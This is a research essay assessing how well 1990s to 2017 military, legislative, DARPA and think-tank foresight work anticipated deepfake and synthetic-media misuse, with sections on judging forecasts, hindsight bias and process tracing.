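# Did foresight exercises anticipate the misuse of synthetic media?

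## What foresight exercises are and how to judge a warning

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that machine learning has generated or substantially altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, traces the word to late 2017, when a Reddit user with the handle "deepfakes" released face-swapped videos, mostly pornographic ones of celebrities who had not consented.

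Governments, police bodies and think tanks were writing about the misuse of synthetic media tools before most people had heard of them. Much of that writing came out of foresight exercises, which are organised attempts, with a stated method and participants, to identify possible futures so that someone can act on them. It is hard to judge whether the exercises anticipated what fraudsters, propagandists and schoolchildren later did with the tools, because a reader in 2026 who knows what happened can find a sentence in almost any long report that seems to predict it.

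### The technology up to late 2022

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. One neural network makes images while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves by training against the other. The first GAN faces were small and crude, but in February 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) described the newest synthetic images as nearly indistinguishable from photographs.

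Working systems for face manipulation and voice cloning appeared in 2016 and 2017. Face2Face, a 2016 research system, transferred one person's expressions onto another person's face in an existing video. The Reddit videos relied on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a face into a short code and then rebuilds it. The software used one shared compressor and a separate rebuilder for each person, so it could read an expression from one face and draw it on the other. In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated a program that could generate new words in a recorded speaker's voice. The following April, the Montreal start-up Lyrebird announced that it could imitate a voice from about a minute of audio.

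Large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text, became part of the discussion in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version because it feared misuse. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) presents the episode as the prime example of how sensitive publication in this field had become.

In 2022, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion let the public make pictures from typed descriptions, and on 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answers questions and writes text on request. The image tools used diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the move from GANs to diffusion eliminated the unstable training and the inconsistencies over time that examiners had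 used as forensic clues.

Late 2022 is therefore the natural cut-off for "before generative AI spread", and the incident counts roughly fit it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of press reports whose counts partly reflect what journalists noticed. Monthly counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The cut-off is only approximate, though, because the statistical break moved back to March 2022 when the paper adjusted for press attention and the availability of the tools.

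### Scans, scenarios, assessments and forecasts

Reports about the future make several kinds of statement about a subject such as voice-cloning fraud, and each kind should be judged by a different standard.

Horizon scanning is the search for early signs of change. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* calls these weak signals. They begin as background noise, or as something new and surprising, and may later turn out to be part of a pattern. A horizon scan might contain the sentence "Several start-ups now sell software that imitates a voice from a short recording." This sentence reports a present fact, gives no probability, and leaves the reader to work out what follows. Governments do a lot of horizon scanning. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and lists interpreting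 early signals as one of the difficulties.

A scenario describes a possible future that is plausible but is not a prediction. One might describe a clerk in 2022 who pays an invoice because a caller imitating her director's familiar voice insists on it. The Government Office for Science recommends a simple way of building scenarios, in which participants choose two large uncertainties and cross them to make a grid. Its example crosses Britain's standing in innovation (leader or follower) with the openness of nations (open or closed), which gives four worlds in which to test a policy. Other writers write single stories, such as the mock incident report by Brundage and colleagues in which a bomb inside an office-cleaning robot kills a finance minister.

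Threat assessments come mostly from police and intelligence bodies, which have to decide where to put their people. "Organised fraud groups are likely to adopt voice cloning within two years, and losses could be severe" is a typical sentence. It judges likelihood and seriousness in words, which is a weakness. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's study of past predictions, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that terms like "possibly" and "likely" can stand for very different degrees of confidence.

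A forecast is specific enough to be scored by a given date, such as "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2020 a criminal will have stolen more than 100,000 dollars with a cloned voice." The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This event did happen, since *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) records a fraud of about 243,000 dollars that relied on the cloned voice of a chief executive. The forecaster therefore scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. A perfect score is zero, and a person who answers "50 per cent" to everything gets 0.25. One bad score means little, because it takes dozens of questions to start distinguishing between forecasters.

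Few warnings about synthetic media came in that form, and neither did many older predictions on other subjects. Muehlhauser contrasts two older forecasts. One, from 1972, said that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check (the measured figure was about 370). The other, from 1964, said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can judge it without first deciding what counts as reliable.

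### Five questions to ask of a warning

Since a numerical score is usually out of reach, five plainer questions have to do.

1. Did the warning name the harm? A reader should be able to recognise the event when it comes. "Disinformation" covers almost anything, whereas "a forged recording of a candidate, released two days before a vote" does not.
2. Did it describe the mechanism, meaning the tool, the channel and the moment at which the victim is deceived? A bank or a telephone company needs this in order to know where it could step in.
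3. Did it identify the likely perpetrators and victims? A foreign intelligence service and a classmate with a phone call for different laws.
4. How long was the lead time? Two clocks are possible. One stops at the first well-documented case, the other at the first large-scale harm, and they can differ by years.
5. Did it rank the harm against others? A flat list gives no help to an official with one budget.

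According to Raza, of 389 research papers from 2017 to 2025 that proposed ways of detecting a particular kind of deepfake, 276 (71 per cent) dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures. One dealt with sexual images that private individuals make of people they know, which Raza judges the largest harm by number of victims. Several early warnings mentioned both dangers, but researchers had to choose which detectors to build, so a warning's ranking of the dangers matters too.

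Two examples show how the questions work. In its introduction, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) warns in general terms that advances in synthetic media could be used to impersonate people, sway public opinion or spread doubt about all media. A year earlier, Brundage and colleagues had described software that gathers a victim's online information and writes to the victim in the style of a real contact. They added that chatbots might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat".

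| Question | *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Partly: three broad effects, no event to look for | Yes: a false contact wins the victim's trust and extracts information or access |
| Mechanism | No | Yes: personal data, imitated style, then a false face on a call |
| Perpetrators and victims | No | Partly: anyone with visible contacts could be a victim; the attacker has no description |
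| Lead time | None for impersonation | Under three years or almost six, depending on the clock |
| Ranking | No | No |

The 2019 paper's remark about impersonation described the present, since the paper lists harms already under way, including face swaps that harassed journalists and synthetic voices used in financial crime. The remark introduces a discussion of how researchers should publish and was not offered as a forecast. The lead time for the 2018 sentence depends on which later case is used to measure it. In 2020, Aliman and colleagues listed a case in which a scammer obtained about 287,000 dollars with a deepfake video impersonation. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of 25 million dollars after a video call on which every other participant was synthetic.

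Even the better warning clearly passes only two of the tests, and a strict reader could reject one of those passes. Brundage and colleagues wrote about chatbots that hold a conversation. Both cases fit that description if any forged face on a call counts, but neither clearly fits if the machine must do its own talking. They also limited their report to technology that was available or plausible within five years, a period ending in February 2023, but qualified this idea with "perhaps eventually". The Arup case came eleven months after that period ended.

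### How a record of warnings can mislead

That latitude lets hindsight bias affect how people read a warning. Psychologists have studied this bias in more than 800 papers, and *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of them, describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that people felt before an event. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment, participants read about an obscure historical conflict and estimated how likely each possible ending had been. Those who had learned the ending thought it more probable, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment, from 2021 with 890 participants in the relevant study, and two failures. The wider literature does not rest on that one experiment, and guarding against the bias takes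 little effort. A reader can take the warning exactly as published and ask which other events would have fitted it equally well. A warning about a false face in a video chat would have fitted a romance scam or a sham job interview as well as it fits the Arup case.

Choosing which predictions to count distorts an assessment just as much. Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. Both lists are accurate, but neither settles whether long-range forecasting works. Assessments should therefore cover whole reports, including their misses. One that credits Brundage and colleagues with anticipating the video call should also count their exploding cleaning robot, which has no known real-world counterpart.

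A long list of possible events is likely to include some that happen, even if each one is unlikely. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* lists 25 possible disruptions for 2030 to 2050. If each had only a 10 per cent chance of happening, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent, and on average two or three would happen. A publisher could present those as proof of foresight. So a hit from a list of 25 deserves less credit than a hit from a list of three, unless the compilers had ranked it near the top.

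Brundage and colleagues stated that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and the OECD's toolkit has a similar notice that its disruptions "are not predictions". These disclaimers are honest, because scenarios are meant to make people think through a situation before they are in it. But they also mean that a scenario can never be wrong, so it should not be credited with a correct prediction. A fair test is whether an official or a bank manager who took the scenario seriously would have prepared for something close to what happened.

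### Earlier attempts to score foresight

Other fields have tried to evaluate their own foresight exercises. Conservation scientists ran a global horizon scan in 2009 and reviewed it a decade later in *Ten Years On*. Of the 15 topics they had picked, five, including microplastic pollution, seemed to have had widespread effects, six moderate effects and one a low effect, while three had not emerged. That looks respectable for issues chosen partly because few people knew of them. However, the scanners assessed their own work, and they had no baseline, such as a list drawn up quickly by a few well-read biologists, to compare it with. In Spain, Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, set out to test how accurately a national scan had identified disruptive health technologies between 2016 and 2023.

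The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts questions with a fixed set of mutually exclusive answers (will this country's borders expand, contract or stay the same by this date?), so that he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. In his 2005 results, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, although Muehlhauser checked the scores and found the drop smaller than he had assumed. Brundage and colleagues also chose a five-year horizon. Muehlhauser found a handful of studies of predictions made ten or more years ahead and commissioned another, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. The predictions were too vague or came without probabilities, and he found no convincing baseline for comparison.

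No known published study scores the foresight reports on synthetic media. Raza's paper comes closest, but it compares detection research with recorded harm and does not cover government and think tank reports. It is also explicitly a position paper, and its counts come from keyword rules that nobody has checked against a hand-labelled sample, though Raza broke ties against the paper's thesis. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) covers AI as a whole, comparing the risks that developers report with 967 risks from 43 published frameworks and with 869 recorded incidents. Aliman and colleagues grouped past incidents, including deepfakes, by the aims of the people responsible, and warned that such a review can only reveal past patterns.

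### Telling a cause from a coincidence

An accurate warning may change nothing, and a warning that comes before a decision may not have caused it. Suppose a think tank warns of sexual deepfakes in March, a newspaper exposes a scandal over them at a school in June, and a parliament bans them in November. The dates alone cannot show whether the warning or the scandal moved the legislators.

Political scientists handle such cases with process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. In an abstract on BetterEvaluation, James Mahoney divides the job into showing that the earlier event took place, that the outcome occurred, and that the event caused the outcome. Published reports and laws make the first two easy to show. For the third, Collier sets out four tests,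 which differ in whether a claim must pass them to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

A hoop test looks for something that must be there if the claim is true. The claim that the think tank caused the bill fails this test if the drafters had finished the bill before March, but passing the test doesn't confirm the claim. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as an internal memo that adopts the report's definition and gives the report as the reason. Finding such a memo confirms the claim, but not finding one weakens it only somewhat, since ministries don't publish most of their memos. A straw-in-the-wind test looks for evidence that favors the claim but doesn't prove it, such as a minister's attendance at the launch of the report. Collier calls a test doubly decisive when passing it confirms the claim and eliminates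 its rivals, but adds that social scientists seldom manage to eliminate a rival for good.

In a 2019 addendum he recommends later work that uses Bayesian probability to treat these categories as matters of degree. Suppose that, before looking at any files, an observer puts the odds that the think tank's report caused the ban at 1 to 3, and that the memo would turn up 40 per cent of the time if the report had caused the ban and 5 per cent of the time if it had not. The memo is eight times as likely if the claim is true, so finding it raises the odds to 8 to 3 and the probability from 25 to about 73 per cent. The inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets other readers see which ones they disagree with.

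The addendum also discusses political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude each other. The scandal may have supplied the votes and the report the wording of the offence. In that case, it is more useful to ask what the law would have looked like without the report than which of the two caused it. A minister who has already promised a ban may cite a report only to support that decision, so a citation made after the promise is weak, "straw in the wind" evidence of the report's influence, even if it appears prominently in the preamble.

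## Before 2017: early warnings about digital forgery and the first detection programme

Warnings about computer-forged video predate the word "deepfake" by more than twenty years. Several of the most specific came from the US military in the 1990s and mostly concerned forgeries that the United States would broadcast to an enemy.

### The faked surrender

In *Information Warfare*, George Stein (1995), a professor at the US Air Force's Air War College, proposed adding Hollywood's existing methods of combining live actors with computer graphics to the American arsenal. In his example, American specialists would fabricate a meeting between a "digitized" enemy leader and a "digitized" Jimmy Carter, at which loyal soldiers hear that they should stop fighting and go home. The specialists would broadcast the film through a commercial satellite without its operator's knowledge. Meanwhile, they would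 contact selected people in the country over computer networks, confirming the film to some and giving others slightly misleading accounts of their own government's likely response. Stein wanted to deny commanders a reliable picture of events, so that their decisions no longer bore any rational relation to their goals.

He cautioned that much of this was "unofficial speculation" and conceded that the technology might not be ready. A year later he returned to the idea in a foresight exercise, Air Force 2025. The Air Force's chief of staff had ordered this study of what the United States would need to remain the dominant air and space power, and it set out five alternative futures for 2025 and an intermediate one for 2015. In *Information Attack*, Stein (1996) wrote that satellite broadcasts of "video-morphed" news, in which an enemy leader announces surrender, were "easy to imagine". (Morphing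 uses a computer to blend one image into another.) But he doubted that they were the best use of space, because a false transmission is wasted if the enemy never receives it. He put more weight on corrupting data inside the enemy's own systems, for instance by inserting readings that made a rival's missiles look inaccurate.

Stein's example does well on the five questions. He described a recognisable event, gave the channel, identified the people to be deceived, and ranked the idea below an alternative. The lead time was about a quarter of a century, as a crude fake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms appeared in March 2022. However, the forger in Stein's example is the United States. He wrote that defence deserved at least equal attention, but an official trying to protect American or allied viewers would have learned little from the example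 about who might target them.

Others in the Pentagon knew that the tools were spreading. At a 1998 conference, John Yurechko of the Defense Intelligence Agency showed a 1938 photograph of Stalin beside Nikolai Yezhov, then head of Soviet state security. The agency had airbrushed Yezhov out almost without a trace, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon labels computer morphing a war crime* (1999). Yurechko said that forgers could do the same to video, and that viewers saw such tricks every day in television commercials.

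In the Department of Defense's *An Assessment of International Legal Issues in Information Operations* (May 1999), government lawyers concluded that it would be a war crime to broadcast a morphed image of an enemy's head of state falsely telling his troops that there was a cease-fire. The law of war forbids perfidy, which is treachery that exploits the protections the law gives, and for similar reasons it forbids false reports of a cease-fire.

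Some planners read this as a ban on all such forgeries. Gregory O'Brien, a US Navy lawyer, disagreed in *Information Operations and the Law of Perfidy* (2001). He imagined NATO interrupting Yugoslav television during the 1999 bombing with a forged, exhausted Slobodan Milosevic, who tells viewers that he will soon send "appropriate instructions" to his commanders. Soldiers desert, and the war ends in under two weeks instead of nearly three months. O'Brien's legal test was whether a deception leads the enemy to rely on a protection under the law of war and then betrays that reliance, as feigning surrender does. Ordinary misinformation does not meet that test, and his forged Milosevic never mentions a cease-fire. O'Brien added that imitated voices might serve their purpose even if they fail under close scrutiny, which is also true in telephone fraud.

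The lawyers' opinion governed what American forces might broadcast. It did nothing to help anyone detect a forgery.

### Congress legislates early

The same lawyers remarked that legislatures seldom foresee a problem and solve it before anyone needs the solution. Congress had tried to do that three years earlier, in the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996. This was legislative anticipation rather than a foresight exercise, because the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing and drafted findings but did not set out to explore a range of possible futures.

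The findings in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1995* (1996) describe how offenders could use computer imaging. They could alter images of real abuse so that nobody could identify the child, or tell whether there had been a child at all. They could also produce images to suit their individual preferences and turn innocent pictures of children into sexual ones. The committee saw a distinct injury to any child whose face appeared in an image, even if the body was someone else's, because the image invades the child's privacy and "can haunt the minor for years to come". The Department of Justice worked closely with Congress on the findings, according to the department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2467*.

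The Act, which the president signed on 30 September 1996, widened the legal definition of child pornography to include any sexual image that "appears to be" of a minor, any that a seller promotes in a way that gives that impression, and any altered so that an identifiable child seems to take part. Possession carried up to five years in prison, and production or distribution up to 30, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Virtual Child Porn Just as Illegal*.

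An adult-entertainment trade association and others challenged the first two of these provisions, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck both down as overbroad in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Under earlier rulings, the government could ban obscene works, which a court has to judge as a whole, and pornography that shows real children, obscene or not, because making it abuses them. The 1996 definitions also covered images that fitted neither category, including scenes in serious films with no child actors. Nobody had challenged the provision on altered pictures of identifiable children, so it stayed in force.

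The surviving provision is the one closest to later sexual deepfakes, which typically put a real person's face on another body. For victims under 18, federal law had covered this 21 years before the Reddit videos, but the Act gave adults no such protection.

In 1996 the committee had also feared that the existence of the technology would help the guilty, because prosecutors might be unable to prove that a photograph showed a real child. After the ruling, defendants consistently argued that the images in their cases could be virtual, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The PROTECT Act of 2003* (2003). A federal court in New Mexico acquitted one defendant on one set of images, and another in Maine let a defendant withdraw a guilty plea. Prosecutors dropped many cases. Writers on deepfakes later used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage of dismissing a genuine recording as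 fake, and these defendants benefited from it early. The committee's fear came true partly because the Court had struck down its remedy, the words "appears to be", which had meant that the government did not have to prove that the child was real.

Senators introduced a replacement on 15 May 2002, a month after the ruling, and the committee cited the ruling as its reason. This led to the U.S. Congress's *Prosecutorial Remedies and Other Tools to end the Exploitation of Children Today* (2003), or PROTECT Act, which became law on 30 April 2003. Under the committee's version, prosecutors could make their case by showing that an ordinary person would take a computer image for a real child. Defendants could then avoid conviction by proving that no real child was involved in making it, unless the image was an altered picture of an identifiable child.

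In the committee's 2003 report, the senators also wrote that leading experts agreed the cost of generating realistic images of this kind was prohibitive and would remain so for the foreseeable future. The bill that the Senate passed, as published by the U.S. Congress, emphasised possibility rather than cost, finding that the technology to generate realistic images of children "will soon exist, if it does not already". The two statements can both be true, but cost is the better guide to how common such images will be. The experts' judgement held for about nineteen years, until image generators reached the public in 2022. However, their forecast included no date, so legislators could not tell from it when to revisit the question.

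### Media Forensics, 2015 to 2021

By 2015 the US military was worried about the danger forged pictures posed to its own analysts. On 29 September that year the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, invited proposals for a programme on visual media forensics, which establishes whether a picture or video is authentic. The agency said in its notice, *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), that the playing field "currently favors the image manipulator" and that it wanted to level the field by automating the assessment of images and videos. The programme began in 2016.

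According to DARPA's account of the programme, the US government used to collect imagery with its own systems and could be sure of its integrity. Phones and digital cameras then let people everywhere take and share pictures, and editing software let unskilled users alter them, sometimes for propaganda. Route Fifty's report on the planned programme, *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images*, cites a photograph of a missile test that Iran released in 2008. American newspapers ran it on their front pages before anyone established that it was doctored. Analysts had few commercial tools and relied on their own experience, which made the work "more art than science" in DARPA's words.

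In August 2016, DARPA's *Fourandsix Sole Source Announcement* set out a contract of about 500,000 dollars to buy Izitru, an existing forensic tool, from Fourandsix Technologies, including the source code and unlimited rights for the government. University groups did new research. One group, described in Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics*, drew on seven universities and aimed to test an image's integrity and reconstruct its history of changes.

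Matt Turek, who later ran the programme, explained its three levels of checking in a talk that GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* reports.

1. Digital integrity: are the pixels consistent with one another? A patch from another photograph may not match its surroundings.
2. Physical integrity: does the scene obey the laws of physics? If a boat is moving, its wake should look like the wake of a real boat.
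3. Semantic integrity: does the picture agree with other things that the analyst knows to be true?

Weather checks are an example of the third level. Researchers collected pictures with reliable place and time data, looked up the weather for each place and time, and trained a neural network to estimate temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. An analyst can compare the network's estimate for a doubtful picture with weather records for its claimed place and date. The programme combined the evidence from all three levels into a single integrity score.

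MediFor was more likely a response to a problem analysts already had than a result of foresight about AI. The reasons DARPA gave for it mostly concerned phones, social media and ordinary photo editing, and the example in the press was a seven-year-old Photoshop hoax. Foresight about AI remains possible, since the first GAN was more than a year old when DARPA issued its notice, and the agency's account mentions "automated manipulation algorithms" alongside editing software. The programme's timing for deepfakes probably owed a good deal to luck, but its design also helped. Because physical and semantic checks do not depend on which tool made the forgery, the programme had something to offer when face-swapped videos arrived in late 2017.

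It adjusted to some new dangers more than others. By the time of Turek's talk, GovCIO Media was listing election and evidence tampering, blackmail, propaganda and targeted misinformation among the problems posed by convincing fakes. The list omitted sexual images, although the Reddit videos were mostly pornographic, and the detection research that Raza counted has the same gap.

### Semantic Forensics and the handover

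DARPA announced a successor to MediFor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), in August 2019. It covered text and audio as well as images and video, and it excluded proposals that relied on sensor noise patterns or fingerprints, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Posts Presolicitation Notice for Semantic Media Detection Concepts* (2019). Sensor noise is the faint pattern that an individual camera leaves in every picture, and a break in the pattern can reveal an edit. MediFor had already funded work on pixel-level traces, so DARPA may have excluded these methods partly to avoid funding the same work again. DARPA's *SemaFor* gives another reason, which is that forgers can often fool statistical detectors with a little more data, computing power or work on their algorithms.

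The new programme instead looked for mistakes of meaning, such as a face with mismatched earrings, which generators made because they learned from data without understanding what they drew. DARPA argued that this gave defenders an advantage, because a forger has to get every detail right while a detector needs to find only one error. If a suite has 20 independent detectors and each catches 10 per cent of fakes, together they catch 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But if each detector also wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine pictures, the suite wrongly flags 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. On a platform where nearly every upload is genuine, most alarms would then be false.

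SemaFor also aimed to identify who had made a fake and why. DARPA (2021) named four teams, led by the company Kitware, Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley, to write algorithms for detection (whether something is false), attribution (whether it comes from its claimed source) and characterisation (whether the intent was malicious). Other teams, including Google, NVIDIA and New York University, were to work out what an adversary might do next and turn it into test problems, which made foresight part of the programme. MediFor's public notices describe no such task. DARPA (2019) had promised increasingly difficult tests that would represent new or emerging threats. In 2021 the agency warned that the ability to fabricate whole news stories, with matching photographs and videos, "may not be far off". ChatGPT and the public image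 generators were released the following year, though convincing video took longer.

It is harder to establish how well the detectors coped with those generators. When DARPA announced the teams in 2021, Turek said that it was "currently" very difficult for a generator to get all the semantics right, and the case for SemaFor depended on that remaining true. Diffusion models have since removed some of the clues that examiners used on GAN images. In a budget document for 2025, quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake*, DARPA says that statistical techniques had been successful but are "now insufficient" on their own, especially when a fake combines several media. DARPA had a reason to stress the threat when asking for money, but it was also admitting the limits of methods it had funded. *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, an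 evaluation that drew on the programme, covers 111 tasks across text, images, audio and video and reports both strengths and vulnerabilities in the detectors.

DARPA opened the work to outsiders in March 2024, when SemaFor was in its final phase. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) credits the two programmes with "hundreds of analytics and methods". It announces a public catalogue of open-source tools and AI FORCE, a series of open contests to build models that tell fully synthetic images from authentic ones. The contest rules count a photograph as authentic even if someone has edited it by conventional means, though DARPA had set out to catch such pictures in 2015.

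In 2025, almost ten years after the first call for proposals, the agency gave the company Aptima a contract to find markets for the tools and build prototypes for use outside the military. Biometric Update suggests newsrooms, social media companies and election officials as possible users. Recorded deepfake incidents began to surge in 2023, a year before the public catalogue was available to newsrooms looking for help.

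## 2017: scenario reports begun before deepfake videos circulated

While DARPA's teams were learning to detect doctored photographs, others were considering what would happen when computers could generate photographs, voices and letters from scratch. In July 2017, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* through Harvard University's Belfer Center. In September, *The MADCOM Future* (Chessen, 2017) described machines that would write propaganda tailored to individual readers. Brundage and colleagues held a workshop in February 2017 and published the resulting report a year later.

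Allen, Chan and Chessen wrote their reports before the Reddit videos appeared at the end of 2017, which makes those reports a better test of foresight than most later ones. Brundage and colleagues also began theirs before then, but had time to add a passage about the videos before publishing.

The similar warnings in these three reports are not three independent opinions, however. Allen co-wrote the 2018 report with 25 others, that report cites both of the 2017 ones, and all three draw on much the same demonstrations of face and voice manipulation.

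### A report for the head of IARPA

Allen and Chan wrote for the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. They looked at how governments had handled earlier technologies with both peaceful and military uses, such as nuclear energy and biotechnology, and asked how AI would affect military, informational and economic power. They discussed forgery under informational power.

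Allen and Chan began with what laboratories could already do. New software could manipulate faces and voices, and other programs could produce realistic pictures from a written description or write news reports from election results and sports statistics. From this, they concluded that amateurs would soon be able to forge photo-realistic video, audio and documents on a large scale.

The forecast was right about the direction of change, but "soon" was imprecise. Amateurs were swapping faces on Reddit within about five months, although the software needed a large collection of pictures of each face. They could not forge a realistic scene from a typed description until 2022 at the earliest. The forecast could therefore have been judged wrong in 2020 and right in 2023.

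Allen made the wider argument to a general audience in Wired's *AI Will Make Forging Anything Entirely Too Easy* (2017). He began with James Comey, the dismissed FBI director, who had told a Senate committee that he hoped there were tapes of his disputed conversations with President Trump. Comey wanted tapes because a recording can settle a dispute that would otherwise be one person's word against another's. Allen expected AI to stop recordings from settling such disputes, and he and Chan thought this would damage trust in courts, the press and government.

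The report has six scenarios about information, and some have little to do with forgery. In one, surveillance becomes so thorough that guerrilla warfare ends. In another, a country gains a decisive advantage from machine analysis of intelligence. A third describes propaganda that people in authoritarian states cannot tell from fact, and a fourth describes a struggling free press. The remaining two are the most useful for judging the report.

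In one of Allen and Chan's scenarios, an official or officer receives instructions on a video call from an impostor who looks and sounds like a superior, so the organisation can no longer rely on staff recognising a face. They had military command in mind, but a company that took the scenario seriously could have told its staff to ring the director back on a known number before paying anyone. That advice would have covered the Arup fraud.

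The other scenario is a market panic. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell and recovered within minutes. Chessen, who also used the case, put the temporary loss at more than 100 billion dollars. Allen and Chan asked readers to imagine a similar attack in which forged media and networks of automated accounts backed up the false report. Changing one part of a harm that has already occurred is a sound way to build a scenario. The closest real event was fairly mild. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved share prices.

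One of the report's eleven recommendations directly concerned forgery, proposing that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US technical standards, and the National Security Agency look for technical ways to counter it. The others mostly dealt with war games, research funding, treaties and the safety of military systems.

Weapons also drew much of the public attention. The Washington Times (2017) summarised the report's coming AI arsenal as robot assassins, very fast cyberattack machines, driverless car bombs and swarms of explosive drones, a list that omits forgery. The emphasis on weapons had some basis, since drones have become a central weapon in Ukraine, but robot assassins and driverless car bombs have not become common. For an official worried about fraud or elections, the useful warning was a small part of a 132-page report on military power.

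### Propaganda at almost no cost

Matt Chessen, a career diplomat at the US State Department, spent 2016 and 2017 as a fellow at George Washington University, studying how AI would affect propaganda. His report does not name anyone who commissioned it. The Atlantic Council, the Washington think tank that published it, added a notice that it did not necessarily endorse his conclusions. Chessen did desk research, then wrote three scenarios for the next ten years.

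MADCOM is Chessen's label for AI built into "machine-driven communications" tools for computational propaganda, or political manipulation through social media, personal data and automated accounts. In 2017, people wrote the messages, and the automated accounts, or bots, posted them, "liked" them or flooded a rival's hashtag with gibberish. One person with little technical knowledge could run hundreds of bots. Chessen expected machines to write the messages too.

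His imagined system infers a person's personality, politics and fears from commercial databases and social media. It writes comments and whole articles to suit that person, argues through a chatbot, and alters video and audio of politicians to fit its story. It also tests different messages on people with similar characteristics and keeps the messages that work. In one example, personal threats don't frighten a journalist, so the system threatens the journalist's family. When it detects fear, it poses as members of a local hate group to keep up the pressure.

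Once one such system exists, another copy costs almost nothing, so Chessen foresaw millions of them running around the clock. If a message is free, a propagandist has no reason to check whether the recipient is human, so machines will often send propaganda to other machines.

The cost argument has held up, since ChatGPT made fluent, tailored prose available to anyone about five years later. Chessen's claim that tailored messages would change minds is weaker. He cited research that inferred people's traits from their Facebook "likes", and the boasts of data companies such as Cambridge Analytica, which said it held three to five thousand data points on each person. But a company can know a voter's personality without knowing how to change the vote. Brundage and colleagues were more careful, writing that it was unclear how far political bots succeeded in shaping opinion.

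He came closest to a proper forecast when he said that in ten years "you won't be able to tell whether you're interacting with a human" online. The date is September 2027, but he did not say how long the conversation would last, how hard the person would be looking for signs of a machine, or whether voice and video counted. The forecast has already largely come true for short written exchanges with an unsuspecting reader. A test in which an expert could ask anything for an hour would be much stricter, and it is unclear from his wording which test should apply.

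Chessen's scenarios differ mainly in how governments and companies react.

- In "A World Gone MADCOM", governments are slow to act. Several fall after faked videos show their leaders in compromising situations, an authoritarian wins the US presidency with the help of machine propaganda, and Iran breaks up in civil war.
- In "Muddling Through", platforms build detectors, propagandists adapt, and the cycle repeats, with the propagandists usually a little ahead. Partisans who think that the filters are biased set up their own social networks. A US law against blatantly fake information proves hard to enforce.
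- In "Lockdown", states create a second internet that requires a government-issued identity. Platforms become liable for everything their users post, and politicians in office use their control over information to stay there.

"Muddling Through" best matches the years since, although no single event settles the matter. No known faked video has brought down a government, and nobody has built the second internet. Chessen had called the general picture, in which machine speech drowns out human conversation, "highly probable", which is a stronger claim than presenting it as one possibility. So far, that claim looks exaggerated.

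He might have avoided some of this by giving more weight to one of his own footnotes, which lists three unknowns that would decide the outcome. One is whether the new tools would be worth the trouble when plain bots and human trolls were already available. A propagandist with a cheap method that works has little reason to replace it, but most of the main text assumes that propagandists will switch.

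Chessen recommended that Congress give the Department of Homeland Security the job of protecting the public from foreign online propaganda, set up an independent centre to coordinate the government's response, and create a national commission on data privacy and disinformation. Chessen also recommended amending the Privacy Act, on the grounds that it prevented agencies from analysing foreign campaigns online. Under the proposals, Homeland Security would copy the methods that cybersecurity teams use to track threats and share information, and the State Department would prepare sanctions and consider export controls on some AI tools. Technology companies would turn detection on by default, as email providers do with spam filters.

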